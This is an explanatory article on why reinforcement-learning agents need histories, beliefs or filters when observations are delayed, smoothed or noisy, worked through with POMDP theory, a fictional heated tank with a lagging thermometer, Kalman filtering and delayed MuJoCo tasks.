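# Why reinforcement-learning agents need histories when observations are late and smoothed over past states

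## Markov states, histories and beliefs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. At each time step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ from its environment and chooses an action $a_t$. The environment responds with a number, the reward $r_t$, and moves on to the next step. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the aim of training is a policy with a high expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

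$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent gains slightly by finishing sooner.

Many standard methods let the policy use only the latest observation. That works when the observation contains everything about the present that matters for the future, but many sensors don't provide this. A thermometer's reading lags behind the water temperature, a camera image reaches a robot after it has moved, and a day's count of epidemic cases mixes infections from many earlier days. The agent then has to estimate the present from earlier observations and its own past actions. Which part of the past it needs depends on the sensor's flaw.

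### The Markov property and value learning

The state $s_t$ is the condition of the environment at step $t$. It is a Markov state if it makes the rest of the past useless for predicting future states and rewards:

$$\Pr(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t) = \Pr(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \dots, s_0, a_0)$$

The position of a swinging pendulum does not meet this condition on its own, because the pendulum passes through the same point in both directions, but position and velocity together do. When the agent sees a Markov state directly, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP).

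Ordinary value learning depends on this property. The value $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards under a given policy, and with Markov states it satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t = s \,\right]$$

Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses the equation to update the agent's estimates. After each step, the agent shifts its estimate of $V(s_t)$ a little towards $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$. Q-learning, a widely used relative, does the same for pairs of a state and an action, and uses the value of the best next action in place of $V(s_{t+1})$. Both methods can update before the episode ends because they use one stored number in place of all later rewards. This is valid only if the future from $s_{t+1}$ does not depend on how the agent got there.

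Suppose the current reading is not a Markov state. For example, each episode starts with the reading p or the reading q, with equal probability. The next reading is always x, and the episode then ends with a reward of 1 if it started with p and 0 if it started with q. An agent that treats readings as states learns a value of 1/2 for x, so TD learning gives both p and q the value $\gamma/2$. The true average return is $\gamma$ after p and 0 after q.

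*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of error to test for missing information. It compares the TD estimate with a Monte Carlo estimate, which averages whole returns and needs no Markov assumption. It proves that the gap between them is exactly zero in every MDP and almost always non-zero in a broad class of problems where the agent sees too little. Switching to Monte Carlo estimates altogether would make the estimates vary more, because a whole return depends on a long run of random actions, transitions and rewards, as Ahilan (2023) points out in *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning*. It would also not separate the two situations behind x.

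*Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) reports that Q-learning with incomplete observations copes well with small violations of the Markov property. However, it is no longer guaranteed to converge, and it oscillates in some simple environments.

### Hidden states and histories

The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Its state is still Markov, but the agent receives only observations of it. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a POMDP by its sets of states, actions and observations and three functions. The transition model $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $R(s, a)$ gives the expected immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The observation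 model $O(o \mid s', a)$ gives the probability of observation $o$ when action $a$ has led to $s'$.

A memoryless policy uses only the latest observation. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building where a T-junction sometimes looks like an L-junction. Without memory, the robot must take the same action in every place that looks the same, so it can easily get stuck in a loop. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore give an example in which an agent must reach a printer and every deterministic memoryless policy takes infinitely many steps on average.

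Randomness helps a little, since the robot sometimes picks the right turn by chance. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) gives an extreme case with three states, two actions and an observation that never changes. The best policy that applies the same memoryless rule at every step randomizes, taking one action with probability about 0.39. Randomness gives no such gain in an MDP, because some deterministic policy is always optimal.

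To do properly better, the agent needs its history, which is the record of all observations and actions so far:

$$h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Kara, Saldi and Yüksel (2021) point out in *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces* that past observations can carry information about the future state even when the agent has the current observation. The best policy that uses the whole history is at least as good as the best memoryless one, because it can ignore the older entries. But with only two possible observations and two actions, there are more than 500 billion possible histories by step 20, so an agent that learned a separate value for each would almost never encounter the same one twice.

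### The belief and the Bayes filter

The belief compresses the history without losing anything that matters for the decision. It is the probability distribution over present states given the history, $b_t(s) = \Pr(s_t = s \mid h_t)$. The agent does not have to go back through the whole record to compute it. A Bayes filter updates the old belief in two steps. It first predicts, passing the old belief through the transition model for the action just taken:

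$$\bar b_{t+1}(s') = \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)$$

Then it reweights each state by the likelihood of the new observation in that state, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{O(o_{t+1} \mid s', a_t)\; \bar b_{t+1}(s')}{\sum_{s''} O(o_{t+1} \mid s'', a_t)\; \bar b_{t+1}(s'')}$$

Kaelbling and colleagues use the example of a corridor of four squares, numbered from west to east, with a goal at square 3. The other three squares look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent is equally likely to start on square 1, 2 or 4.

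The agent moves east. The prediction step gives probabilities of 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300 for the four squares. The agent observes "no goal", so the reweighting step sets the probability of square 3 to zero and rescales the rest, giving 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After a second move east and another "no goal" observation, the belief is 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent is now probably at the east end and should turn back. A memoryless policy would have to choose its action the same way after both moves, because the observations were the same.

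The probabilities depend on the actions as well as the observations. If the first move had been west, the same "no goal" observation would have left probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0 and 0.05.

The belief is a sufficient statistic for acting optimally, so an agent that knows the belief gains nothing from the rest of the history. The expected reward of an action, $\sum_s b_t(s) R(s, a)$, depends on the past only through $b_t$. The probability of each possible next observation is the denominator of the reweighting step, which depends only on $b_t$ and the action. The next belief follows from $b_t$, the action and the observation. Two histories that end in the same belief therefore give the same probabilities for every later sequence of observations and rewards, whatever the agent plans to do, and the same action is best after both. The belief is itself a Markov state, and the POMDP becomes an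 MDP whose states are beliefs.

The agent needs the whole distribution, not just the most likely state. After the first move east, squares 2 and 4 each have probability 0.45, and the goal lies east of one and west of the other. An agent that kept only its best guess would have no record of its uncertainty, and so no reason to take an action that would resolve it, such as looking for a landmark.

This theory predates most of reinforcement learning. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, set out the general framework for a discrete set of states. Operations researchers took it up, and Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, illustrated it with machine maintenance, where the controller sees only outputs that depend probabilistically on the machine's internal condition.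 They proved that with finitely many decisions left, the best achievable payoff is a piecewise-linear, convex function of the belief. This is because any fixed plan has a payoff that is linear in the belief, and the best payoff at each belief is the maximum over all such plans. Sondik (1978), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon*, treated the case where decisions continue indefinitely.

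Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994), in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, brought the approach to planning in artificial intelligence. They found the existing algorithms highly inefficient and proposed a faster one, and their 1998 article became a standard reference. Exact solutions are still feasible only for small problems, for reasons discussed with the combination lock below.

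### Late, smoothed and noisy readings

One formula covers most of the sensors in the cases that follow:

$$o_t = \sum_{i=0}^{n} k_i\, s_{t-\Delta-i} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $s$ is a measurable quantity or a vector of them. The delay $\Delta$ is the number of steps between a state and the arrival of its observation. The weights $k_0, \dots, k_n$ form the kernel, which determines how much each past value contributes to one reading, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. With no delay, a single weight of 1 and no noise, the formula reduces to $o_t = s_t$ and the problem is an ordinary MDP.

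In a POMDP, an observation depends on the present state and not on earlier ones, so the formula fits only if the state is enlarged. Kaelbling and colleagues note in a footnote that this can always be done. The new state is the list $(s_t, s_{t-1}, \dots, s_{t-\Delta-n})$. It contains every value that enters the reading, and the environment updates it by adding the newest value and dropping the oldest. The list is Markov, so everything about beliefs carries over. The drawback is again size. With ten possible values, a delay of three steps and a kernel of three weights, there are already a million possible lists.

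A delay leaves the information in $o_t$ exact but out of date. If that is the only defect, the agent knows $s_{t-\Delta}$, and by the Markov property

$$\Pr(s_t \mid h_t) = \Pr(s_t \mid s_{t-\Delta}, a_{t-\Delta}, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

The agent can ignore older observations. It needs only the last observed state and the list of actions it has taken since then, which together form the augmented state.

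A kernel with several weights combines values from different times into one reading, so many different sequences of values can produce the same reading. With two equal weights, a reading of 20 could come from a steady value of 20 or from a jump from 10 to 30. The agent can use earlier readings to distinguish these cases. If they show that the previous value was 10, the present one must be $2 \times 20 - 10 = 30$. Recovering the original values this way is called deconvolution.

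An agent cannot separate noise from signal in a single reading, but it can reduce the error by averaging many readings. The less accurate the sensor, the more readings it needs. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent may listen as often as it likes before opening one. If listening is right 85% of the time, the best policy is to wait until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is right 65% of the time, the difference must be five.

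So an agent needs mainly its past actions if its observations are only delayed, but it needs past observations if they are smoothed or noisy. An agent with a noisy sensor still uses its actions in the prediction step, and a real sensor's readings may well be delayed, smoothed and noisy at once.

### Three ways of using a history

A window stores a fixed number of recent observations, and often actions, unchanged. Recurrent memory stores a fixed-size vector, which a neural network recomputes at every step from the old vector, the last action and the new observation. An explicit filter stores a belief, or an estimate of the state, which it updates with a model of the environment and the sensor.

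Sinha and Mahajan treat Markov states, histories and beliefs as versions of an "agent state" $z_t$ that the agent updates by a rule $z_{t+1} = \phi(z_t, o_{t+1}, a_t)$. Such a summary loses nothing if it predicts the expected reward of each action and its own next value as accurately as the full history does.

The belief meets both requirements. A window of recent observations in general does not, because an observation that has just dropped out of it may still matter. Recurrent memory can in principle retain information from the distant past, but training does not guarantee that it will. Murphy adds that recurrent policies typically do not plan actions to gather information, since they have no explicit record of uncertainty, although some forms of training can produce such behaviour.

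The belief is the only one of the three with a guarantee, but people still use the others because the filter needs $T$ and $O$, which a reinforcement-learning agent usually lacks at the start. Sinha and Mahajan note that even with a known model, tracking the belief can require too much computation for the small computers inside robots. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual compromise in deep reinforcement learning, a policy that summarises the history in a learned vector.

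An imperfect summary can also make the values an agent learns depend on the policy that gathers its data. In *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025) study a variant of Q-learning with an extra term that can, for example, encourage exploration. They prove that, even on summaries that fail the two conditions, it converges under mild assumptions as long as the policy stays fixed. The values it converges to depend on the policy because the policy determines how often each hidden state lies behind a given summary. In the earlier example, reading x was worth 1/2 only because p and q were equally common. If the agent's exploration led to p three times as often as to q, the same algorithm would settle on 3/4.

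## A heated tank with a slow, late thermometer

A tank of water with a heater and a poor thermometer is enough to show all three sensor defects at once. The tank below is fictional, and its round constants keep the arithmetic short. Temperatures are in degrees above the surroundings. At each step the tank keeps nine tenths of its temperature and gains the heat that the agent adds:

$$s_{t+1} = 0.9\, s_t + a_t$$

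A constant action of 5 holds the tank at 50, because $0.9 \times 50 + 5 = 50$.

The thermometer's sensing element has its own temperature $z_t$, which moves a fifth of the way towards the tank's temperature at each step. The agent receives it two steps late, with noise $\varepsilon_t$:

$$z_t = 0.8\, z_{t-1} + 0.2\, s_t, \qquad o_t = z_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t$$

The element's kernel has the weights 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and so on, each 0.8 times the one before. After a sudden change in the tank, the element covers 67% of the change in five steps and 91% in eleven. Many real sensors lag like this. In *Response time correction of slow-response sensor data*, Dølven, Vierinen and colleagues (2022) study underwater gas sensors in which gas must diffuse through a membrane to reach a measuring chamber. They model the chamber with the continuous-time version of the same rule, in which the gas pressure inside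 changes at a rate proportional to the difference between the pressures outside and inside.

### Recovering the temperature from exact readings

Suppose first that there is no noise. Then $o_t = z_{t-2}$ and $o_{t-1} = z_{t-3}$, and the agent can solve the element's equation for the tank temperature:

$$s_{t-2} = \frac{o_t - 0.8\, o_{t-1}}{0.2} = o_t + 4\,(o_t - o_{t-1})$$

This is deconvolution in its simplest form. The agent takes the latest reading and adds four times its last change. The result is two steps old, so the agent then applies the tank's equation twice, using the actions it has taken in the meantime:

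$$s_t = 0.81\, s_{t-2} + 0.9\, a_{t-2} + a_{t-1}$$

Suppose the last two actions were both 5 and the latest reading is 50. If the previous reading was also 50, the tank was at 50 two steps ago and is at 50 now. If the previous reading was 48, the tank was at $50 + 4 \times 2 = 58$ two steps ago and is now at $0.81 \times 58 + 4.5 + 5 = 56.48$. An agent that wants 50 at the next step should add 5 in the first case and switch the heater off in the second. A memoryless policy can't do both, because the latest reading is the same in both cases. The agent needs the previous reading to undo the smoothing and the last two actions to account for the delay.

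The Markov state of the tank and thermometer consists of three numbers, $s_t$, $z_{t-1}$ and $z_{t-2}$. If the agent could see the tank temperature, that alone would be enough to control the tank, but the element's values are needed to predict the readings. Without noise, the agent can calculate all three from $o_t$, $o_{t-1}$, $a_{t-1}$ and $a_{t-2}$, so a window of two readings and two actions is as good as the full history.

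### What noise does to the calculation

Now give each reading independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The inversion divides by 0.2, and the noise gets divided along with the signal. The error in $s_{t-2}$ has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{0.5 \sqrt{1 + 0.8^2}}{0.2} \approx 3.2$$

If the element is slower, with weights of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the agent has to add 19 times the last change rather than four. The error is then about 13.8, even though the thermometer's readings are just as precise.

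Without noise, the slow element would be no harder to invert than the fast one. Reza and Faraji (2026), in *Space-Time Information Interchangeability in Dynamical Systems*, distinguish observability from stable recovery. A state is observable if different states always produce different noiseless records. Stable recovery also requires those records to differ by enough to stand out from the noise. With the slow element, tanks at 50 and 60 degrees produce readings that differ at first by only half a degree, which is the size of the noise.

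The usual remedy is to assume that the true signal is fairly smooth. Dølven and colleagues assume that the gas concentration changes in straight lines between points a fixed time apart, and fit those lines to all the measurements by least squares. In a simulation of a sudden jump, points too close together gave a noisy estimate and points too far apart blurred the jump. In an Arctic field test, the coefficient of determination between a slow methane sensor and a fast one beside it, which is 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.18 to 0.91 after the correction.

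An agent can't expect to do as well with the same method, because it always has to act at the end of its record, before later readings arrive. Dølven and colleagues correct a finished record, so they have later readings for most moments, and their estimates become more uncertain near the ends of the record.

It can, however, use more of the past. If nothing but the agent's actions affects the tank, the agent can fit the two equations to a longer run of readings by least squares. The standard deviation of the error in $s_{t-2}$ then falls quickly:

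| Readings used | Error in $s_{t-2}$ |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.19 |

This improvement is much faster than plain averaging would give. Noise dominates the small difference between two successive readings, but over ten steps the element has had time to respond. The tank's equation also helps. Running it backwards divides by 0.9 at each step, so an error of one degree in $s_{t-2}$ would imply an error of 2.6 degrees nine steps earlier, which is easier to detect. The fit needs the actions from the same period because without them the agent couldn't tell whether the tank was warming by itself or being heated.

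A reinforcement-learning agent can get such a history as a window of recent measurements and actions. *Active Flow Control for Bluff Body Drag Reduction Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does this for a drag-reducing controller that has only pressure sensors. Each entry in the window pairs a pressure measurement with the preceding action. The window makes the agent's input larger, and Alves Neto's survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) warns that agents can need more data to learn as the window gets longer.

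### The Kalman filter and the limit set by disturbances

Real tanks also lose heat to draughts and gain cold water from leaking valves. Suppose such disturbances add a random amount $w_t$ to the temperature at every step, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1. By the time a reading is ten steps old, ten disturbances have changed the tank's temperature. The least-squares fit above gives old readings too much weight, and the two-reading inversion gives them none.

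The Kalman filter finds the best compromise. It is the Bayes filter for the case where all equations are linear and all noise is Gaussian. The belief is then a Gaussian distribution too, so the filter has to store only its mean $\hat x$ and its covariance matrix $P$. For the tank, the filter works on the enlarged state $x_t = (s_t, z_{t-1}, z_{t-2})$, which evolves as

$$x_{t+1} = F x_t + B a_t + \text{disturbance}, \qquad F = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

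The reading is the third component plus noise, so $o_t = H x_t + \varepsilon_t$ with $H = (0, 0, 1)$. In the prediction step, the filter moves the estimate forward and adds the uncertainty $Q$ that the disturbances bring:

$$\hat x^- = F \hat x + B a_t, \qquad P^- = F P F^\top + Q$$

In the update step, it compares the new reading with the one it expected, and corrects the estimate in proportion to the surprise:

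$$\hat x = \hat x^- + K\,(o_{t+1} - H \hat x^-), \qquad K = \frac{P^- H^\top}{H P^- H^\top + R}, \qquad P = (I - K H)\, P^-$$

$R$ is the variance of the reading noise, here 0.25. The gain $K$ is larger when the prediction is more uncertain relative to the reading. *A Structured Optimal Controller for Irrigation Networks* (2022) uses the ratio of these two variances as a tuning setting. Its filter follows a simple model of the water levels in the short term and the measurements in the long term.

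Once the filter's gain settles, a reading one degree higher than expected raises the estimate of the tank's present temperature by 1.0 degree. In the two-reading inversion, one extra degree in the latest reading raises the estimate by 4.05 degrees. If the disturbances were only a tenth as large, the filter would raise its estimate by 0.08 degrees for a reading one degree higher than expected, because the tank's equation would then be more reliable than the thermometer.

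Unrolling the filter's updates gives the weight of each reading in the current estimate. From the newest reading backwards, the weights are about 1.01, 0.28, −0.06, −0.17, −0.16, −0.11 and −0.06, and soon become negligible. The inversion's weights are 4.05 and −3.24. Like the inversion, the filter subtracts older readings from newer ones to undo the smoothing, but it spreads the subtraction over several readings and amplifies the noise much less.

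The disturbances set a floor under the error. The table compares four ways of estimating the present temperature when the disturbances have a standard deviation of 1:

| Information used | Error in $s_t$ |
| --- | --- |
| Last two readings, inverted, and last two actions | 2.9 |
| All past actions, no readings | 2.3 |
| All past readings and actions, Kalman filter | 1.6 |
| Exact value of $s_{t-2}$ and last two actions | 1.35 |

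The last row shows the limit that the delay imposes. Two disturbances have entered the tank since the newest reading left the element, and no amount of history contains information about them. The remaining gap between 1.35 and 1.6 comes from the smoothing and the noise. The first row is worse than the second, so an agent would do better to ignore this thermometer than to invert it naively. Ignoring it is possible only because the effect of the tank's starting temperature fades. A system that accumulated its disturbances, instead of losing a tenth of them at each step, would drift steadily away from any estimate based on actions alone.

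Disturbances also determine how long a history is worth keeping. In the tank, the influence of an old reading on the estimate shrinks by about 40% per step, or by about 18% if the disturbances are a tenth as large. Kozdoba, Marecek and colleagues prove in *On-Line Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2018) that this decay is exponential whenever disturbances reach every component of the state. A short window can then come close to the full filter, but without disturbances it may not. In their example, the hidden value never changes, so the best estimate is essentially the average of all the readings, and an old reading counts as much as the latest one. Reza and Faraji describe the limits of lengthening the window. A longer window never increases the error of the best estimate, but with disturbances the error only falls towards a fixed limit, and if that limit is too high for the task, no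 window is long enough.

Enlarging the state also works when only some of the readings are late. *A Tutorial to Multirate Extended Kalman Filter Design* (2025) discusses biogas plants, where some sensors report at once and laboratory results come back much later. When an operator takes a sample, the filter adds a copy of the current state to its state and keeps the copy fixed. Until the result arrives, the filter tracks how errors in the copy relate to errors in the present estimate. It then uses the result to correct the copy and, through this relation, the present estimate. After the correction, it deletes the copy.

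All of this depends on having the right equations. Salaris, Mazomenos and colleagues (2026), in *Computer vision enabled oxygen sensing*, tested several methods on a real sensor, a glowing film that dims as oxygen diffuses into it. Classical methods designed to invert the lag did worse than fixed calibration curves that ignored it. A neural network given several consecutive camera images of the film had the lowest error. A version given a single image had a 34% higher error, and its estimates jumped in physically impossible ways.

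That 34% probably understates how much history would help with an ordinary thermometer. The film is uneven, and Salaris and colleagues report that its brighter regions respond more slowly. One image therefore contains many readings with different lags. Comparing a fast region with a slow one gives some of the information that a single-point sensor could provide only through its earlier readings.

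An agent can also learn the constants of the filter. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Representations in State-Space Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, built Kalman filters into an agent's network and trained the whole network only to increase the return. On nine simulated control tasks with noisy observations, this agent did significantly better than one with the same network but no update step in the filter. Three widely used alternatives (a gated recurrent network, a transformer and a newer design called Mamba) did barely better than a memoryless agent on some of the tasks. Without noise, the agent with the filter still generally matched one that saw the true state, while the network without the update step and the transformer fell well short on some tasks. On tasks that mainly required remembering something for a long time, the agent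 with the filter learned more slowly than the three alternatives.

### Moving averages can hide a pattern completely

Other sensors report the average over a fixed period. Guo and Huang (2015), in *State estimation incorporating infrequent, delayed and integral measurements*, give the example of chemical plants, where it takes time to collect a sample and more time to analyse it. The measured concentration is then both an average and late. For the tank, a moving average over $m$ steps, without delay, would be

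$$o_t = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} s_{t-i} + \varepsilon_t$$

A moving average needs a larger state than the slow element, even though its kernel is finite and the slow element's is infinite. In the slow element, every old temperature fades by the same factor at each step, so the single number $z_t$ summarises them all. In a moving average, each temperature keeps its full weight until it drops out, so the Markov state has to contain $s_t$ and all $m - 1$ temperatures before it.

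A moving average can also destroy information that the slow element only weakens. If the temperature swings above and below its mean in a cycle of exactly $m$ steps, every average covers one full cycle and the swings cancel. DSPRelated's *Running Sum Lowpass Filter* gives the general formula. An average over $m$ steps multiplies an oscillation with a period of $p$ steps by

$$\frac{\sin(\pi m / p)}{m \sin(\pi / p)}$$

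and delays it by $(m-1)/2$ steps. The factor is zero for periods of $m$, $m/2$, $m/3$ and so on, as long as the period is longer than one step. It can also be negative. University of Potsdam's *Better Avoid Running Means* (2017) demonstrates both effects with an average over 11 points: a wave with a period of about 11 disappears, and a wave with a period of 7 comes out upside down, even after correction for the delay. By the formula, the second wave also shrinks to a fifth of its size. An agent that took such readings at face value would heat when it should cool. The slow element never does this. The most it can do is reduce an oscillation to a ninth of its size, when the temperature alternates at every step.

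No deconvolution based on the readings alone can recover a cancelled cycle, because a tank with the cycle and a tank without it produce identical readings. The tank's equation can settle the matter, though. With $m = 5$ and no disturbances, all five temperatures in the average follow from the oldest one and the four actions since then:

$$5\, o_t = (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561)\, s_{t-4} + \text{known terms from the actions} + 5\,\varepsilon_t$$

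One reading is enough to solve for $s_{t-4}$, and the error in the estimate of the present temperature is then only 0.4. A five-step cycle doesn't prevent this, because the tank doesn't oscillate by itself. Only the agent's heating could have caused the cycle, and the agent has a record of that heating.

The average does permanently hide a cycle if the cycle continues on its own, its period equals the length of the averaging window, and the agent doesn't already know about it. Suppose the tank stands outdoors, the sensor reports 24-hour averages, and the agent doesn't know how far the temperature swings between day and night. Every average covers one whole day, so the agent can't learn the size of the swing from any number of readings. Random disturbances are an intermediate case. They contain fluctuations of every period, and the average removes those with a period of $m$ steps and weakens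 those with periods close to it. To estimate these fluctuations, the filter has to rely on prior information about the typical size of the disturbances.

### Rewards computed from the reading

So far only the observations have come from the thermometer, but in practice the reward often does too, because the designer has no better measurement. Suppose the reward at each step is minus the gap between the reading and a target of 60. In the original tank, with the slow element and the two-step delay, one extra unit of heat at step $t$ raises the tank by a full degree at step $t+1$. It doesn't affect the readings until step $t+3$, and its effect on them peaks at 0.54 degrees at step $t+8$.

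If the tank was too cold, the reward therefore improves most about eight steps after the action that helped. An agent that treats the latest reading as the state tends to credit whatever it did just before the improvement, which may even have been switching the heater off. With the enlarged state, or a history that determines it, the reward is again a function of a Markov state and the agent's actions, so value learning can trace the improvement back to the right action. Learning is still slower because the credit has to be carried back across eight steps.

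A longer history doesn't correct the goal itself. Suppose the tank and the element both start at 50, and the agent can cool as well as heat. The sensible policy brings the tank to 60 in one step and holds it there. The element then lags by 8 degrees, then 6.4, then 5.1, and so on, and the lost reward adds up to 40. Another policy heats the tank to 100 for one step, which lifts the element to exactly $0.8 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 100 = 60$, and then cools the tank to 60. Its readings go straight from 50 to 60 and stay there, so it loses no reward, even though the water was 40 degrees too hot for one step. An agent with a good estimate of the hidden temperatures is better able to find this policy.

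Computing the reward from the true temperature avoids the problem and is easy in a simulator. But a reward that arrives immediately is also a measurement of the tank's temperature. If it equals minus the distance between that temperature and 60, an agent that uses past rewards as inputs can calculate the distance without delay. The dissertation *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore assumes that rewards arrive as late as the states they belong to.

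## Simulated robots that see the state a fixed number of steps late

The thermometer in the tank was late, slow and noisy. With simulated robots, researchers can study delay on its own, because the simulator gives them the exact state and they can delay showing it to the agent for as long as they like. Much of this work uses MuJoCo, a physics simulator with a standard set of walking and running tasks. In one task, HalfCheetah, a two-legged body has to run forward as fast as it can. Its state consists of 17 numbers, and the agent controls six joints 20 times a second. In the delayed version, the agent receives the complete, exact state $\Delta$ steps late, so $o_t = s_{t-\Delta}$. With a delay of 20 steps, it sees the body as it was one second ago.

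*Addressing Signal Delay in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) measured how delayed observations affect soft actor-critic (SAC). This widely used algorithm trains two kinds of neural network, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their values. Averaged over four MuJoCo tasks, SAC's score fell to 40% of its undelayed level with a one-step delay and to 5% with a four-step delay.

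### Why the augmented state is Markov

With a delay of $\Delta$ steps, the augmented state is the last seen state followed by $\Delta$ actions:

$$x_t = (s_{t-\Delta}, a_{t-\Delta}, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

The tuple $x_t$ is Markov because the distribution of the next one, $x_{t+1} = (s_{t-\Delta+1}, a_{t-\Delta+1}, \dots, a_t)$, depends only on $x_t$ and $a_t$. The last entry of $x_{t+1}$ is $a_t$, the action the agent takes now, and the actions before it are copied from $x_t$. Only the newly arrived state $s_{t-\Delta+1}$ is uncertain. It resulted from taking action $a_{t-\Delta}$ in state $s_{t-\Delta}$, and $x_t$ contains both, so its probability is $T(s_{t-\Delta+1} \mid s_{t-\Delta}, a_{t-\Delta})$. The later actions in $x_t$ give no further information about this state, because the agent chose them before seeing it.

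The reward needs one more step, because $R(s_t, a_t)$ depends on a state that the agent has not seen. Its expected value is an average over the belief:

$$R_\Delta(x_t, a_t) = \sum_{s_t} b(s_t \mid x_t)\, R(s_t, a_t)$$

This is again a function of $x_t$ and $a_t$. The delayed problem is therefore an ordinary MDP with larger states, and unmodified Q-learning or SAC can solve it. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* credits this result to Altman and Nain (1992) for late observations and to Bertsekas (1987) for actions that take effect late. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003) showed that the two kinds of delay are equivalent and that their lengths add, so if a robot's camera is three steps late and its motors respond two steps late, the agent needs its last five actions.

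As in the tank, the reward has to arrive as late as the state, or $x_t$ would no longer contain all the information the agent has. In HalfCheetah, the reward depends mainly on forward speed, so a reward that arrived immediately would largely reveal the present speed. The problem does not arise if only the actions are late, because the agent already sees the present state. Delaying the reward does little harm to training, because the learner stores its actions and matches each one with the right state and reward when they arrive.

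### Past actions, not past observations

With a pure delay, observations older than $s_{t-\Delta}$ add no information to $x_t$, unlike the earlier readings in the tank. Alves Neto defines a larger augmented state that includes past states as well as past actions, but a pure delay doesn't require the extra states.

Older observations are useless to an agent only if it has kept a record of its actions. An agent without that record that always applies the same deterministic rule to its latest observation can use older observations to infer which actions it took, which helps it work out the present state.

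Wang and colleagues varied the number of past actions in the actor's input, with the delay fixed at four steps. The average score was 48% of the undelayed level with no past actions, 84% with two, 80% with four and 55% with twelve. In theory, the actor needs four, and the difference between the scores for two and four is well within the margin of error. With twelve, the extra eight actions carry no information about the present, but the network has to learn to ignore them.

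### The belief and the cost of randomness

The belief over the present state follows from the transition model. The probability of one particular path from $s_{t-\Delta}$ to $s_t$ is the product of its transition probabilities. The agent has not seen the states in between, so it sums over them:

$$b(s_t \mid x_t) = \sum_{s_{t-\Delta+1}} \cdots \sum_{s_{t-1}} \; \prod_{i=t-\Delta}^{t-1} T(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i)$$

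This is the prediction step of the Bayes filter, repeated $\Delta$ times from a known starting point. There is no reweighting step, because no observation of these later states has arrived.

How much a delay costs depends on how random the environment is. Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021), in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, calculate this for an environment with two states. At each step it switches to the other state with probability $p$, which is at least one half, whatever the agent does. The agent earns 1 if its action matches the present state and 0 otherwise. Its best policy is to bet on the more likely state, which is right with probability

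$$\frac{1 + (2p-1)^\Delta}{2}$$

With $p = 0.9$, the agent is right 66% of the time after a delay of five steps and 51% after 20, which is hardly better than guessing. With $p = 1$ it is always right, however long the delay.

MuJoCo's standard tasks are like the case $p = 1$ because their physics is deterministic, so the last state seen and the actions since then determine the present state exactly. The delay therefore removes no information, except in the first few steps of an episode, before any state has arrived. If an agent still does worse with a delay, it is because it has not learned to use the information available to it.

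### State-space growth and how merging reverses it

Learning is harder because there are so many augmented states: $|S|\,|A|^\Delta$ for $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and a delay of $\Delta$ steps. An environment with 100 states and 4 actions has $100 \times 4^5 = 102{,}400$ augmented states at a delay of 5 steps, and about 105 million at a delay of 10. Derman and colleagues trained Q-learning on augmented states in a maze and found that the number of episodes it needed grew exponentially with the delay. At the longest delays, the table of values no longer fit in memory.

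In MuJoCo the states and actions are continuous, so the agent uses networks instead of a table. The input grows only linearly with the delay, from 17 numbers to $17 + 20 \times 6 = 137$ for HalfCheetah with a delay of 20. But the network has to learn how the 20 actions combine to produce the present state.

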